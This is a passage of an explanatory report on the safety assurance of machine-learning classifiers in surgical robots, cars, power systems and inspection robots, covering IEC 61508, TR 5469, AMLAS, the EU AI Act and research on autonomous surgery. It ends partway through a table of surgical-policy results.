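# Safety and assurance of autonomous decisions in surgery, driving, power management and inspection robots

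## Learned components in safety-critical machines: the background

A safety-critical machine is one whose failure can injure people, destroy property or damage the environment. Examples include surgical robots, self-driving cars, the devices that control and protect electric power networks, and the robots that inspect bridges, pipelines and turbines. For a long time programmers wrote out the behaviour of these machines rule by rule. Many now also contain learned components, whose behaviour engineers have fitted to data by machine learning. A learned component is often a classifier, which sorts what the machine senses into classes, and the machine acts on the class. A misclassification is an output that assigns an input to the wrong class.

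### How a classifier reaches a decision

The input to a classifier is a list of numbers. For a camera image these are the pixel values; for a power line they might be readings of current and voltage. Developers usually start from a training set, a collection of inputs that people have labelled with the right class, and an algorithm adjusts the classifier until its outputs fit the labels. They keep some labelled examples back as a test set and run the finished classifier on them to measure its accuracy, the share of answers it gets right.

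Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026), in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, describe the calculation for a new input in two steps. The classifier first computes one score for each class. In most classifiers the scores are positive and add up to 1, so that they look like probabilities. The classifier then picks the class with the highest score. If p₁(x), …, p_c(x) are the scores of the c classes for an input x, the rule is

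predicted class = arg max p_k(x), over k = 1, …, c

where "arg max" means the position of the largest value in the list.

Suppose a classifier in a surgical robot gives a patch of tissue a score of 0.48 for "artery", 0.45 for "vein" and 0.07 for "fat". It outputs "artery". It would also output "artery" if the scores were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the part of the robot that moves the instrument would receive the same label in both cases. Choosing the highest-scoring class discards the uncertainty in the scores. It also always produces a label, even when the image shows none of the three.

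Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues point out in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* that classifiers can be highly confident and wrong, and that some neural networks give high confidence scores almost everywhere far from their training data. Some errors arise on inputs near the border between two classes, others on inputs that an attacker has altered or that resemble nothing in the training set. Another common cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or test a component and the data it receives in use.

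Many autonomous decisions amount to classification, because a machine has a limited set of actions and often chooses among them by what kind of thing it has detected. The classification determines whether a surgical robot cuts tissue that might be an artery, a car brakes for an object that might be a person, a power controller disconnects a line that might have a fault, or an inspection robot reports a mark that might be a crack. Some learned components instead estimate a quantity, such as a distance or a force. The machine must still compare the estimate with a limit before it acts, and this comparison is also a classification, for example of an object as close enough to brake for.

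### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineering had its vocabulary long before machine learning. The terms are easier to tell apart with an invented example, an automatic saw that cuts boards to length. A classifier labels each image from a camera above the table as "hand" or "wood only". If the label is "hand", the saw brakes its blade.

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a "potential source of harm". A saw's blade is a hazard whether or not anybody is near it, and a hazardous situation begins when a hand comes within its reach. If the saw's classifier then outputs "wood only" and the blade keeps turning, that is a hazardous event, and the cut that may follow is the harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often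 people are exposed to the hazard, how often the hazardous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. Misclassification therefore accounts for only part of the risk, and the same classifier creates far less risk on a saw that operators load from two metres away.

The same guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what counts as tolerable depends on the current values of society. A saw can therefore be safe even though it could cut someone. As an example of how much these values vary, *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) notes that the public accepts far more deaths from motor vehicles than from commercial aircraft.

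The camera, the classifier and the brake together perform a safety function. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the EU's law on machinery, defines this as a function that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. If the saw had a second classifier that graded boards by quality, its errors would waste wood, but it would perform no safety function and would not need to meet the same requirements. Standards grade how reliably a safety function has to work, and many of them call these grades safety integrity levels.

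Any claim that a machine is safe also needs stated conditions. In automated driving, these are called the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body, defines it in the usual way, as the operating conditions a driving system is specifically designed for, including restrictions on weather, place and time of day. Guidance from the University of York requires the vehicle to operate safely inside the domain, detect when the conditions no longer hold, and then reach a safe state, either by handing control to a driver or by itself. The same idea applies to other machines. For the saw, the domain might be indoor light, dry wood, and hands with or without gloves. Stating a domain does not guarantee that the training data cover it. If the developers photographed only white gloves, the training data don't cover an operator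 in brown gloves, even though the stated domain does.

### Standard, law, approval, certification and assurance case

The terms "compliant", "approved" and "certified" for machines refer to different acts by different parties, though people use them interchangeably. None of these acts is the same as an argument that the machine is safe.

The EU's machinery regulation sets health and safety requirements that products must meet before anyone may sell them in the EU. It takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks. EUROGIP gives examples of devices to which the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence could also apply, including a vision system that detects humans, like the one on the saw. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended both regulations in July 2026 to simplify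 them.

A standard is a technical specification that a recognised standards body has adopted, and under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) compliance with it "is not compulsory". The European Commission can ask a European standards body to write a standard in support of a law, which makes it a harmonised standard. Once the EU publishes its reference in the Official Journal, a product built to the standard is presumed, under the machinery regulation, to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may take another route, but then has to demonstrate conformity without that presumption.

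Approval is a public authority's permission to put a product on the market or into use. Whether a product needs it depends on the country. The *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety agency, explains that the United States requires no type approval for motor vehicles. The manufacturer itself certifies that each vehicle complies with the federal motor vehicle safety standards, which are compulsory despite their name. The agency can seek civil penalties if a vehicle does not comply.

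The handbook also uses "certify" for a manufacturer's declaration about its own product. ISO's *Conformity assessment* uses the word more narrowly, for an independent body's written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards, and other organizations do the certifying. A certificate covers only the requirements it names, so a certificate for the saw's electrical insulation is not evidence that the saw can recognize hands.

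Under European machinery law, an independent assessor, called a "notified body", must always take part in assessing some categories of machinery. For a second group, the manufacturer may assess its own product if it builds to harmonised standards, or to equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the relevant requirements. For everything else, the manufacturer assesses its own product without having to meet this condition. A category with serious inherent risk can be placed in the strictest group because no harmonised standards cover it, or because the methods for assessing the risks of a new technology are uncertain. Both conditions could plausibly apply to a learned component.

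An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers usually call it a safety case when safety is its only subject, and *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice back six decades, most notably in the nuclear, defence and automotive sectors. For the saw, the top claim might be that the risk from the blade is tolerable in a joinery workshop. Narrower claims would support it: that the classifier finds a certain share of hands, that the brake stops the blade in time, and that the workshop's lighting stays within limits. Each would need test records or measurements. The developer normally writes the case, and a regulator or certifier may ask for it and dispute it, but the case itself does not authorise anyone to sell the machine. A machine may also comply with every clause of an old standard written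 without learned components in mind, yet lack an assurance case because its makers cannot explain why it is safe.

### Wrong outputs and missing outputs

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, classifies the ways a computer system can fail the people or systems that depend on it. In a content failure, the system delivers wrong information, while in a silent failure it delivers nothing. Classifier researchers generally call a missing output an omission failure, which the rest of the system can notice.

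On the saw, a content failure is the output "wood only" while a hand lies beside the blade. The brake controller cannot distinguish it from a correct "wood only". In an omission failure, a class due every 50 milliseconds does not arrive, and the controller brakes. Engineers prefer omission failures because one prepared reaction covers all of them, whereas wrong outputs look valid and can take as many forms as there are classes. Khokhar and colleagues therefore recommend turning content failures into omissions, without trying to correct the wrong output.

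Components in traditional railway systems exchange messages at fixed intervals. Some of these messages only report that the sender is still running, and if a component sends nothing for several cycles, the system treats it as faulty. Khokhar and colleagues observe that ordinary classifiers fit badly into such a design because they always give an answer. Designers therefore add a safety monitor, which watches another component and can block its output. Engineers call it rejection when the monitor blocks an output because its uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

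Omissions are preferable only where the system can react to them. Varshney and Alemzadeh compare rejection with electrical fuses and the dead man's switch on a train, and note that a person usually steps in to decide instead. When a decision is needed within milliseconds, no person can do so, and only a mechanism that stops the machine in a reasonable manner is useful. Some machines, such as aerospace systems, cannot stop, so the rest of the equipment has to tolerate the missing output and carry on. Avižienis and colleagues therefore distinguish a fail-silent system, which fails by ceasing to produce output, from a fail-safe system, whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. An aircraft's flight computer could easily be fail-silent without being fail-safe.

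Monitors can also err, either by missing a failure or by raising a false alarm, which withholds a correct output. A monitor that rejected every output would let no misclassification through, but it would leave the machine with nothing to act on.

### Why accuracy does not measure harm

Training a classifier usually means minimising its average prediction error. Varshney and Alemzadeh object that this error is an abstract distance between the predicted and true answers, whereas harm depends on how the outcome affects people. Accuracy has the same defect because it counts all errors equally.

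In a hypothetical example, two classifiers for the saw are tested on 10,000 images, of which 100 show a hand and 9,900 show only wood.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Hands missed (of 100) | 40 | 2 |
| Needless stops (of 9,900) | 10 | 198 |
| All errors | 50 | 200 |
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 98.0% |

Classifier A is more accurate than B and makes a quarter as many errors, but 40 of its 50 errors are missed hands. If a needless stop is given a weight of 1 and a missed hand a weight of 1,000, A's errors total 40 × 1,000 + 10 = 40,010 and B's total 2 × 1,000 + 198 = 2,198. A is worse whenever one missed hand counts for more than about five needless stops. A program that ignored the camera and always answered "wood only" would be 99.0% accurate, also better than B, but would miss every hand.

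Accuracy also depends on the mix of images. If half the test images had shown hands, and each classifier had kept its error rate on each class, A would have scored about 80% and B still 98%.

Needless stops can still cause harm. B halts the saw on 2% of the images that show only wood, and the lost time gives an operator a motive to disable the camera. ISO/IEC warn drafters of standards that people sometimes defeat even well-designed protective devices.

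### Four questions to ask of any misclassification

Judging how serious each kind of error is requires knowledge of the machine and its surroundings. Most of that knowledge comes from asking whether anyone can undo the harm, how much time there is to correct the error, whether anyone will notice it, and whether there is a safe state the machine can return to.

Regulators already consider whether an injury can be reversed when they grade its severity. The "degree of reversibility" of an injury is one of the European Union's criteria for deciding which categories of machinery need stricter assessment. OPSS, the British product safety regulator, mentions in its risk lexicon an EU scheme with four grades of severity, which depend partly on whether and how fully an injured person can recover. A board cut to the wrong length can be replaced, whereas surgeons can sometimes reattach a severed finger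 but seldom restore it fully.

Time here means the interval between the wrong output and the harm. A hand ten centimetres from the blade, moving at one metre per second, reaches it in a tenth of a second. A camera that delivers 20 images a second gives the classifier about two chances to detect the hand in that interval, and the brake needs some of the interval too. At fifty centimetres the classifier would have about ten chances, and one misclassified image would matter much less.

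Whether anyone notices an error depends on its direction. The operator sees a needless stop at once. If the classifier misses a hand that happens to withdraw unhurt, nothing visible occurs, and the fault may go unnoticed for months. A badly graded board may end up in a roof, where the error is discovered years later or never.

The saw has a safe state, which is a stopped blade. Other machines have one only some of the time, or must keep working to reach it, as an aircraft must keep flying until it can land. The saw's safe state protects the operator only if the blade stops before the hand reaches it, so its designers must consider the safe state and timing together.

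## Safety requirements that apply across the four sectors

### Three sources of danger

The saw's classifier could output "wood only" when a hand is present because a memory chip in the camera has worn out and corrupts the image. Engineers call this a random hardware failure. Nobody can predict when a particular chip will fail, but test and field data show how often chips of that type fail.

The blade could also keep turning because a programmer swapped the two labels in the code that drives the brake. This is a systematic fault. Every saw of that model has it and will fail in the same way under the same conditions. Replacing the part does not help, because the new part has the same fault. Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its safety functions working correctly. IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, defines a systematic failure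 as one that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation can eliminate.

A system has a functional insufficiency when it works as built but performs too poorly for the situation. An example is a classifier that performs too poorly when the operator wears brown gloves because its training photographs showed only white ones, even though the chip is sound, the code matches its design and the training went to plan. The term comes from road vehicles. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO 26262 covers random hardware faults and systematic faults, and that ISO 21448 adds functional insufficiencies.

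This category overlaps with systematic faults. A classifier with fixed parameters will normally give the same output for the same image, and only retraining or redesign will change that output, so the brown glove case also fits IEC 61508's wording for a systematic failure. The separate name is useful because the remedy differs. An inspector can find the swapped labels by comparing the code with its specification, but in the glove case there is no wrong line of code, and often no written requirement that the classifier violates.

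Most misclassifications are of this kind. Classifier B in the earlier example missed 2 in 100 hands even though its hardware worked and its code did what its programmers intended. Developers expect some of these errors and measure them in ordinary testing.

*Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), the Indian edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 and identical to it in content, describes the problems that functional safety dealt with before AI. When safety functions consisted only of hardware, engineers concentrated on random failures. As software took over many of these functions, they turned their attention to mistakes made during design and development. They could look for such mistakes because someone had first written down what the software should do.

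Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) explain in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* why this does not work for learned components. Nobody can define a hand in pixel values, for instance, so a component that recognises hands has to learn from examples. The specification therefore has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify.

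Established test methods are also less effective for neural networks. The aviation software standard DO-178C, for example, requires tests of every condition that contributes to a decision in the code. A neural network's code contains few such decisions, because its behaviour depends mainly on numerical parameters. Tests could therefore exercise all of the code without showing how the network handles brown gloves.

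### IEC 61508 and its numbers

IEC 61508 first appeared around 1998 and covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry. It separates the equipment under control (here, the saw) from the safety-related system that keeps the equipment in a safe state (here, the camera, classifier and brake). It ranks inherently safe design first among ways of reducing risk, followed by guards and protective devices, then information for users. A safety function counts as a protective device, so designers should add one only after removing what danger they can from the saw itself.

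The standard organises the work into a safety lifecycle of sixteen phases, from concept to disposal. The team defines the machine and its surroundings, analyses the hazards and risks, and sets overall safety requirements. It then divides these requirements among safety functions and other measures, such as a fixed guard. Next, the team plans operation, validation and installation, then designs and builds the safety-related system. After installation, it validates the system against the overall requirements. If the system is later modified, for example by retraining the saw's classifier, the team returns to the earliest phase that the change affects.

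Each safety function receives one of four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest. If the machine needs the function no more than once a year, the level's numerical target is an average probability that the function fails when needed. If the machine needs it more often, or continuously, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
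|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Each band includes its lower limit and excludes its upper one. Suppose the pressure in a boiler would rise too high once in ten years, and society tolerates one burst in 5,000 years. The pressure-relief function may then fail on one demand in 500, a probability of 0.002, which requires level 2.

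The saw belongs in the right-hand column because hands approach the blade far more than once a year. If a hand comes close once an hour and classifier B has only one image in which to detect it, a 2% miss rate produces 0.02 dangerous failures per hour, which is 2,000 times the upper limit for safety integrity level 1. The same miss rate would fall within level 1 if the function had to act less than once a year. A safety integrity level therefore applies to the whole function, including the brake, rather than to the classifier's error rate, and it depends on how often the function must act.

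Engineers can calculate how much random hardware failures contribute to these figures, but not how much design mistakes do, because nobody knows in advance how often an undiscovered mistake will cause a failure. For these systematic faults, the standard therefore prescribes methods of specification, programming and testing that become more demanding as the level rises.

Many hardware failures do no harm if the machine detects them in time. Diagnostic coverage measures how many it detects:

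diagnostic coverage = rate of detected dangerous failures / rate of all dangerous failures

Only automatic tests that run during operation count as detection here. Under the standard, coverage below 60% counts as none, from 60% to just under 90% as low, from 90% to just under 99% as medium, and 99% or more as high.

If the saw's electronics fail dangerously at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and have no diagnostics, the rate is in the band for level 1. If diagnostics detect 90% of these failures and the blade stops as soon as one is detected, the rate of undetected failures is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is in the band for level 2. If they detect 99%, the rate is 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is in the band for level 3. The saw would still have to meet the standard's other conditions for that level, including those on redundancy and development methods.

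Diagnostic tests detect broken parts. A memory test will still pass when the classifier mistakes a brown glove for wood, so a system can have 99% diagnostic coverage and a poor classifier. The standard defines diagnostic coverage through hardware failure rates, so engineers who want to count rejected misclassifications as detected failures have to extend that definition.

### How TR 5469 extends functional safety to AI

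When TR 5469 appeared in 2024, mature functional safety standards did not deal with artificial intelligence, and some prohibited it. The technical report sorts cases by what the AI does in the machine, called the usage level, and by how far known methods can establish its safety. The saw examples in this table are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the saw |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | The classifier that triggers the brake |
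| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but cannot make its decisions | A learned check that reports a dirty lens |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that proposes code for the brake controller |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A tool that helps design a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A learned feeder that changes how often operators reach towards the blade |
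| D | Outside the safety function, and isolated from it | The classifier that grades boards |

Assessors can examine a diagnostic component more or less closely depending on its importance. A lens check, for example, deserves more scrutiny if the whole safety function depends on it than if it is one of many minor checks.

The technology class depends on which safety methods are available. AI belongs to Class I if engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. A simple linear formula with parameters set by hand can qualify. In Class II, the existing standards do not suffice, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In Class III, engineers cannot identify such methods. One component may contain elements of several classes. For example, the program libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the trained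 network more likely belongs to Class II or III.

The technical report identified no methods that would sufficiently reduce the risk of Class III AI at usage levels A to C. At level D, existing standards suffice for AI of any class, because isolation prevents the AI from affecting the safety function. The scheme also assumes that AI at levels A to C learns only during development. It would not suit a saw that kept adjusting its hand detector in the workshop, because the saw's behaviour would gradually depart from what the engineers had tested.

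The classification depends heavily on judgement. Two engineers could agree on everything a network does and still place it in different classes because only one of them considers the additional tests adequate. For Class II, TR 5469 describes how to derive acceptance criteria. Developers define desirable properties for acquiring data, learning and generating outputs, then choose methods to achieve each property and criteria for accepting the results. The criteria may include limits on estimated uncertainty, the quantity on which rejection depends. An overall argument, such as an assurance case, has to connect these criteria with the risk that society tolerates.

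TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no mandatory requirements, according to the certification company Nemko. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification that will contain requirements. BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems — Requirements*, the original proposal, explains that existing general standards do not comprehensively cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes it hard for industries to adopt AI. According to BSI, a joint working group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series.

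The three parts of the series cover requirements, guidance and examples. All three deal with AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a development tool. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for Part 1, describes the requirements as a supplement to the applicable functional safety standards, so IEC 61508 will remain in use. The latest step recorded in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* is the close of comments on a committee draft, on 11 April 2026. A committee draft needs another ballot before publication, and its requirements can still change.

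### Building an assurance case with AMLAS

Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) in 2021. The method divides work on a learned component into six stages. Each stage produces evidence and comes with an argument pattern that developers fill in for their own component.

The work starts with scoping, which the team can do only after a safety analysis of the whole machine. That analysis provides the requirement that the learned component has to meet and a description of the component's role and surroundings. For the saw, the requirement might be "detect a hand at fifty centimetres early enough for the brake to stop the blade".

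The team next translates this into requirements that it can test on a classifier. A performance requirement might allow the classifier to miss one approach in 10,000, with about ten images per approach. A robustness requirement might be that the classifier gives the same result in dim light, with dust in the air, and with gloves of any colour. Someone who understands joinery then has to check that a classifier meeting these requirements would also meet the original requirement.

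Third, in data management, the developers specify what would make the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and collect separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification. This should reveal the missing brown gloves, but only if someone listed glove colours in the requirements. Otherwise, the data can meet every written requirement and still lack brown gloves.

In the model learning stage, developers choose a type of model, train it, test it internally and record the reasons for their choices. They may repeat this many times. The model is then verified, preferably by people who did not build it, using data that the developers have not seen. Some properties can also be proved mathematically, for instance that a small change in brightness cannot alter the output for a given image.

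In the final stage, deployment, the team installs the component in the saw and tests the complete machine in realistic conditions. The team has to consider what the saw does when the classifier is wrong, and how anyone would notice that an assumption no longer holds, for example after a technician installs a different model of camera.

Together, the completed patterns form the assurance case for the component, which supports the case for the machine. Developers often draw an assurance case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. AMLAS is iterative, so the team may go back and collect more data or revise a requirement after a poor verification result. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, also makes the assurance argument part of development from the start, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026).

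An argument that follows all six stages can still be unsound. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* distinguishes three places where a reader can doubt it. On the saw, the context may be wrong, because the workshop is darker than the case assumes. The evidence may be weak, because the verification set contained only 50 gloved hands. The inference may also fail, because good results on separate images do not establish good results on a moving hand. Neighbouring images of a moving hand resemble each other, so the classifier may miss the hand in all ten.

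Researchers have tried to express confidence in a whole argument as a single number, but the calculation depends on partly subjective confidence values for the argument's parts. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* also reports that industry has not agreed on which methods are sufficient to evaluate a learned function in a safety-critical setting. AMLAS requires developers to state and defend their own thresholds rather than supplying them, which at least gives a regulator specific thresholds to dispute.

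### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places its main safety duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent conformity assessment. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III.

Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues throughout the system's life. The provider, normally the company that develops the system, must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must reduce these risks by design where technically feasible, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it sets itself beforehand.

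Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They need to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too readily, and be able to disregard its output or stop it in a safe state. But oversight can also create danger. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who does not know there is black ice on the road and takes control because the car seems too cautious.

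Article 15 requires the system to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its lifetime. The provider must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. The Act sets no minimum accuracy and has nothing equivalent to the bands of IEC 61508. A provider could declare 98% accuracy for classifier B, and whether that was "appropriate" would depend on the risk analysis.

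These requirements apply to the four sectors by different routes and from different dates. The European Union's Digital Omnibus, the amending regulation of July 2026, sets the dates.

| Sector | Legal route | How the high-risk requirements apply | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical robots | Medical device law | Directly, alongside that law | 2 August 2028 |
| Self-driving cars | Vehicle approval law | Through future vehicle rules | None fixed in the Act |
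| Electricity supply | Annex III, for safety components | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Inspection robots | Machinery law | Through additions to the machinery regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

Under the Act, the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, but carmakers do not have to apply those requirements directly. A similar arrangement applies to flying inspection robots, which come under aviation law.

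Machinery was originally in the same position as medical devices, but the Omnibus moved it so that manufacturers would not have to follow two overlapping sets of rules. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation. Ståhl and Romani (2026) object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that this leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years. They describe a forklift whose system fails to recognise a person, so the emergency brake does not engage, and which keeps no record to help find the cause.

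Part of this delay has little to do with the move, because under the amended dates the AI Act's own requirements for safety components of products also do not apply until 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. The machinery regulation's general safety requirements will apply earlier, from January 2027. The new rules must also reflect the Act's provisions on keeping logs and reporting serious incidents, which would address the missing record in the forklift example. But the Commission has not yet written the new rules, so nobody can check whether the protection will be equivalent.

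The European Union's amended definition of "safety component" covers any component intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. It also still covers any component whose failure endangers people or property, whatever its purpose. The accompanying explanation excludes AI that serves only purposes such as convenience, automation or efficiency. Ståhl and Romani also worry that a narrower definition could exclude systems such as AI-supported braking, but emergency braking plainly meets the amended one. Nor could a manufacturer easily avoid the definition by describing a dangerous function as mere automation, because the failure test applies regardless of purpose.

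Older designs are exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it may keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A surgical robot first sold in July 2028 could therefore remain on the market for years, although medical device law would still apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

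### Which documents are binding

The AI Act and the EU's laws on machinery, medical devices and vehicles are binding, each from its own date and within its own scope. IEC 61508, TR 5469 and AMLAS are voluntary, as TS 22440 will be when it is published. Customers can make any of these four documents compulsory by writing it into a contract, and legislators can do so by referring to it in a law.

Harmonised standards are voluntary too, but the presumption of conformity gives them more weight in practice. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines for the high-risk AI standards in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published the first harmonised standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, and the others are still in development. Manufacturers of machinery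 may rely on these standards until machinery has its own. For now, a company that develops a learned safety component for the electricity grid has no harmonised standard that specifies appropriate accuracy or robustness, and has to justify its own choice.

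## Surgery: wrong tissue, wrong position and harm that cannot be undone

In most robotic surgery, the surgeon makes all the decisions. The surgeon moves two handles at a console, and the robot's arms repeat the movements with instruments inside the patient. The best-known such system is the da Vinci, whose American maker, Intuitive, reported more than 3.1 million da Vinci operations in 2025, according to MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*. A misclassification can injure a patient during surgery only if a learned component informs the surgeon's decisions or moves an instrument, so the risk depends heavily on how much the machine decides.

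### Levels of autonomy

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) searched the databases of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found 49 surgical robots that it had cleared for sale in the United States between 2015 and 2023. They graded each robot's autonomy on a five-level scale.

| Level | What the robot does | Cleared robots | Example |
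|---|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | da Vinci |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for one task | 4 | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Also generates a plan for the individual patient | 3 | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants |
| 4, high autonomy | Operates largely independently | 0 | |
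| 5, full autonomy | Operates without any human involvement | 0 | |

At levels 2 and 3, the surgeon reviews the robot's proposed actions and decides which ones it should carry out. A level 4 robot could hand control back to the surgeon when its uncertainty is too high, which would be a form of rejection.

The FDA had authorised more than 50 robotic systems by December 2026, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) report *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*. Surgeons still control operations in hospitals, according to Nordqvist's *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (2026).

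Researchers use several scales of autonomy, so level numbers from different papers must be compared with care. *Surgery 4.0* places robotic bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4, while Lee and colleagues place bone milling at level 3. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at level 0. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that IEC TR 60601-4-1, a technical report on medical equipment with some autonomy, replaces the single number with a description of four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. TSolution One generates the milling plan and executes it, while the surgeon approves the plan and watches the cutting tool. Unlike a level number, this description shows where a person could catch an error.

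A robot can be autonomous without using machine learning. TSolution One mills bone by itself, and neither its FDA documents nor its marketing mentions machine learning. Lee and colleagues found only two robots whose FDA submissions reported machine learning. Those robots used it to help align the system with the patient, steer the camera and take measurements. The makers of three other robots advertised machine learning that did not appear in the FDA's summary documents.

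### Research robots that learn to operate

In *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a da Vinci robot autonomously performed the clipping and cutting steps of a gallbladder removal on pig organs outside the body. The system has two learned components. Every three seconds, the first component, a planner, receives the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera that surgeons insert into the body. It outputs the next step in words, such as "grab gallbladder", a flag for whether the robot needs to correct itself, and a correction, such as "move the right gripper away from me". The second component receives the correction if the flag is on, or the next step if it is off, and turns that instruction into about two seconds of movement.

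The team trained both components on about 17 hours of recordings from 34 gallbladders. According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), in some recordings the operator deliberately caused a failure, such as a missed grasp, and then demonstrated how to recover.

The robot completed all 17 steps on each of eight new gallbladders, with people only loading clips and changing tools. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the planner's accuracy as 97% for choosing the next step, 95% for flagging whether a correction was needed and 70% for choosing the correction from 18 classes. If the planner had an independent 3% chance of choosing the wrong next step at each of the 17 steps, about 60% of operations would contain no such error (0.97¹⁷ ≈ 0.60), and the chance of eight error-free operations would be below 2%. The robot therefore probably made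 mistakes and recovered from them, although some of the planner's errors may have been harmless, such as announcing the next step slightly early.

Eight successes are too few to show that the failure rate is low. A robot that failed in three operations out of ten would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The organs also did not bleed or move with breathing. In a preliminary comparison, the robot was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon.

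Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, moved to live animals. They attached sensors to a surgeon's hand-held instruments and recorded 849 attempts at removing the appendix in four rabbits. They used these recordings to train a policy, a learned component that converts images and instrument positions into movements. The policy then controlled two robot arms in four other rabbits and cut tissue with an electric current. It completed three of the four operations in 15 to 34 seconds each. In the fourth, a conventional limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week. The surgeon supervised throughout, pressed keys to indicate the phase of the operation to the policy, and could take back control at any time.

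Before the animal operations, the team compared 31 designs in a simulator. The results show how poorly offline error, a standard accuracy measure, can track safety. Offline error is the average difference between the movement a policy proposes and the movement the surgeon made in the same recorded situation. To measure danger, the team used "trocar violations". A trocar is the tube in the abdominal wall through which an instrument passes, and a violation occurred when the instrument's shaft strayed more than 10 mm from the trocar point, for instance because the policy pushed too hard on tissue. The table shows five designs that differ in how many blocks of the image network the training could adjust.

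| Adjustable blocks | Offline error | Trocar violations | Reached and gripped the tissue without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| 1 | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| 4 | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

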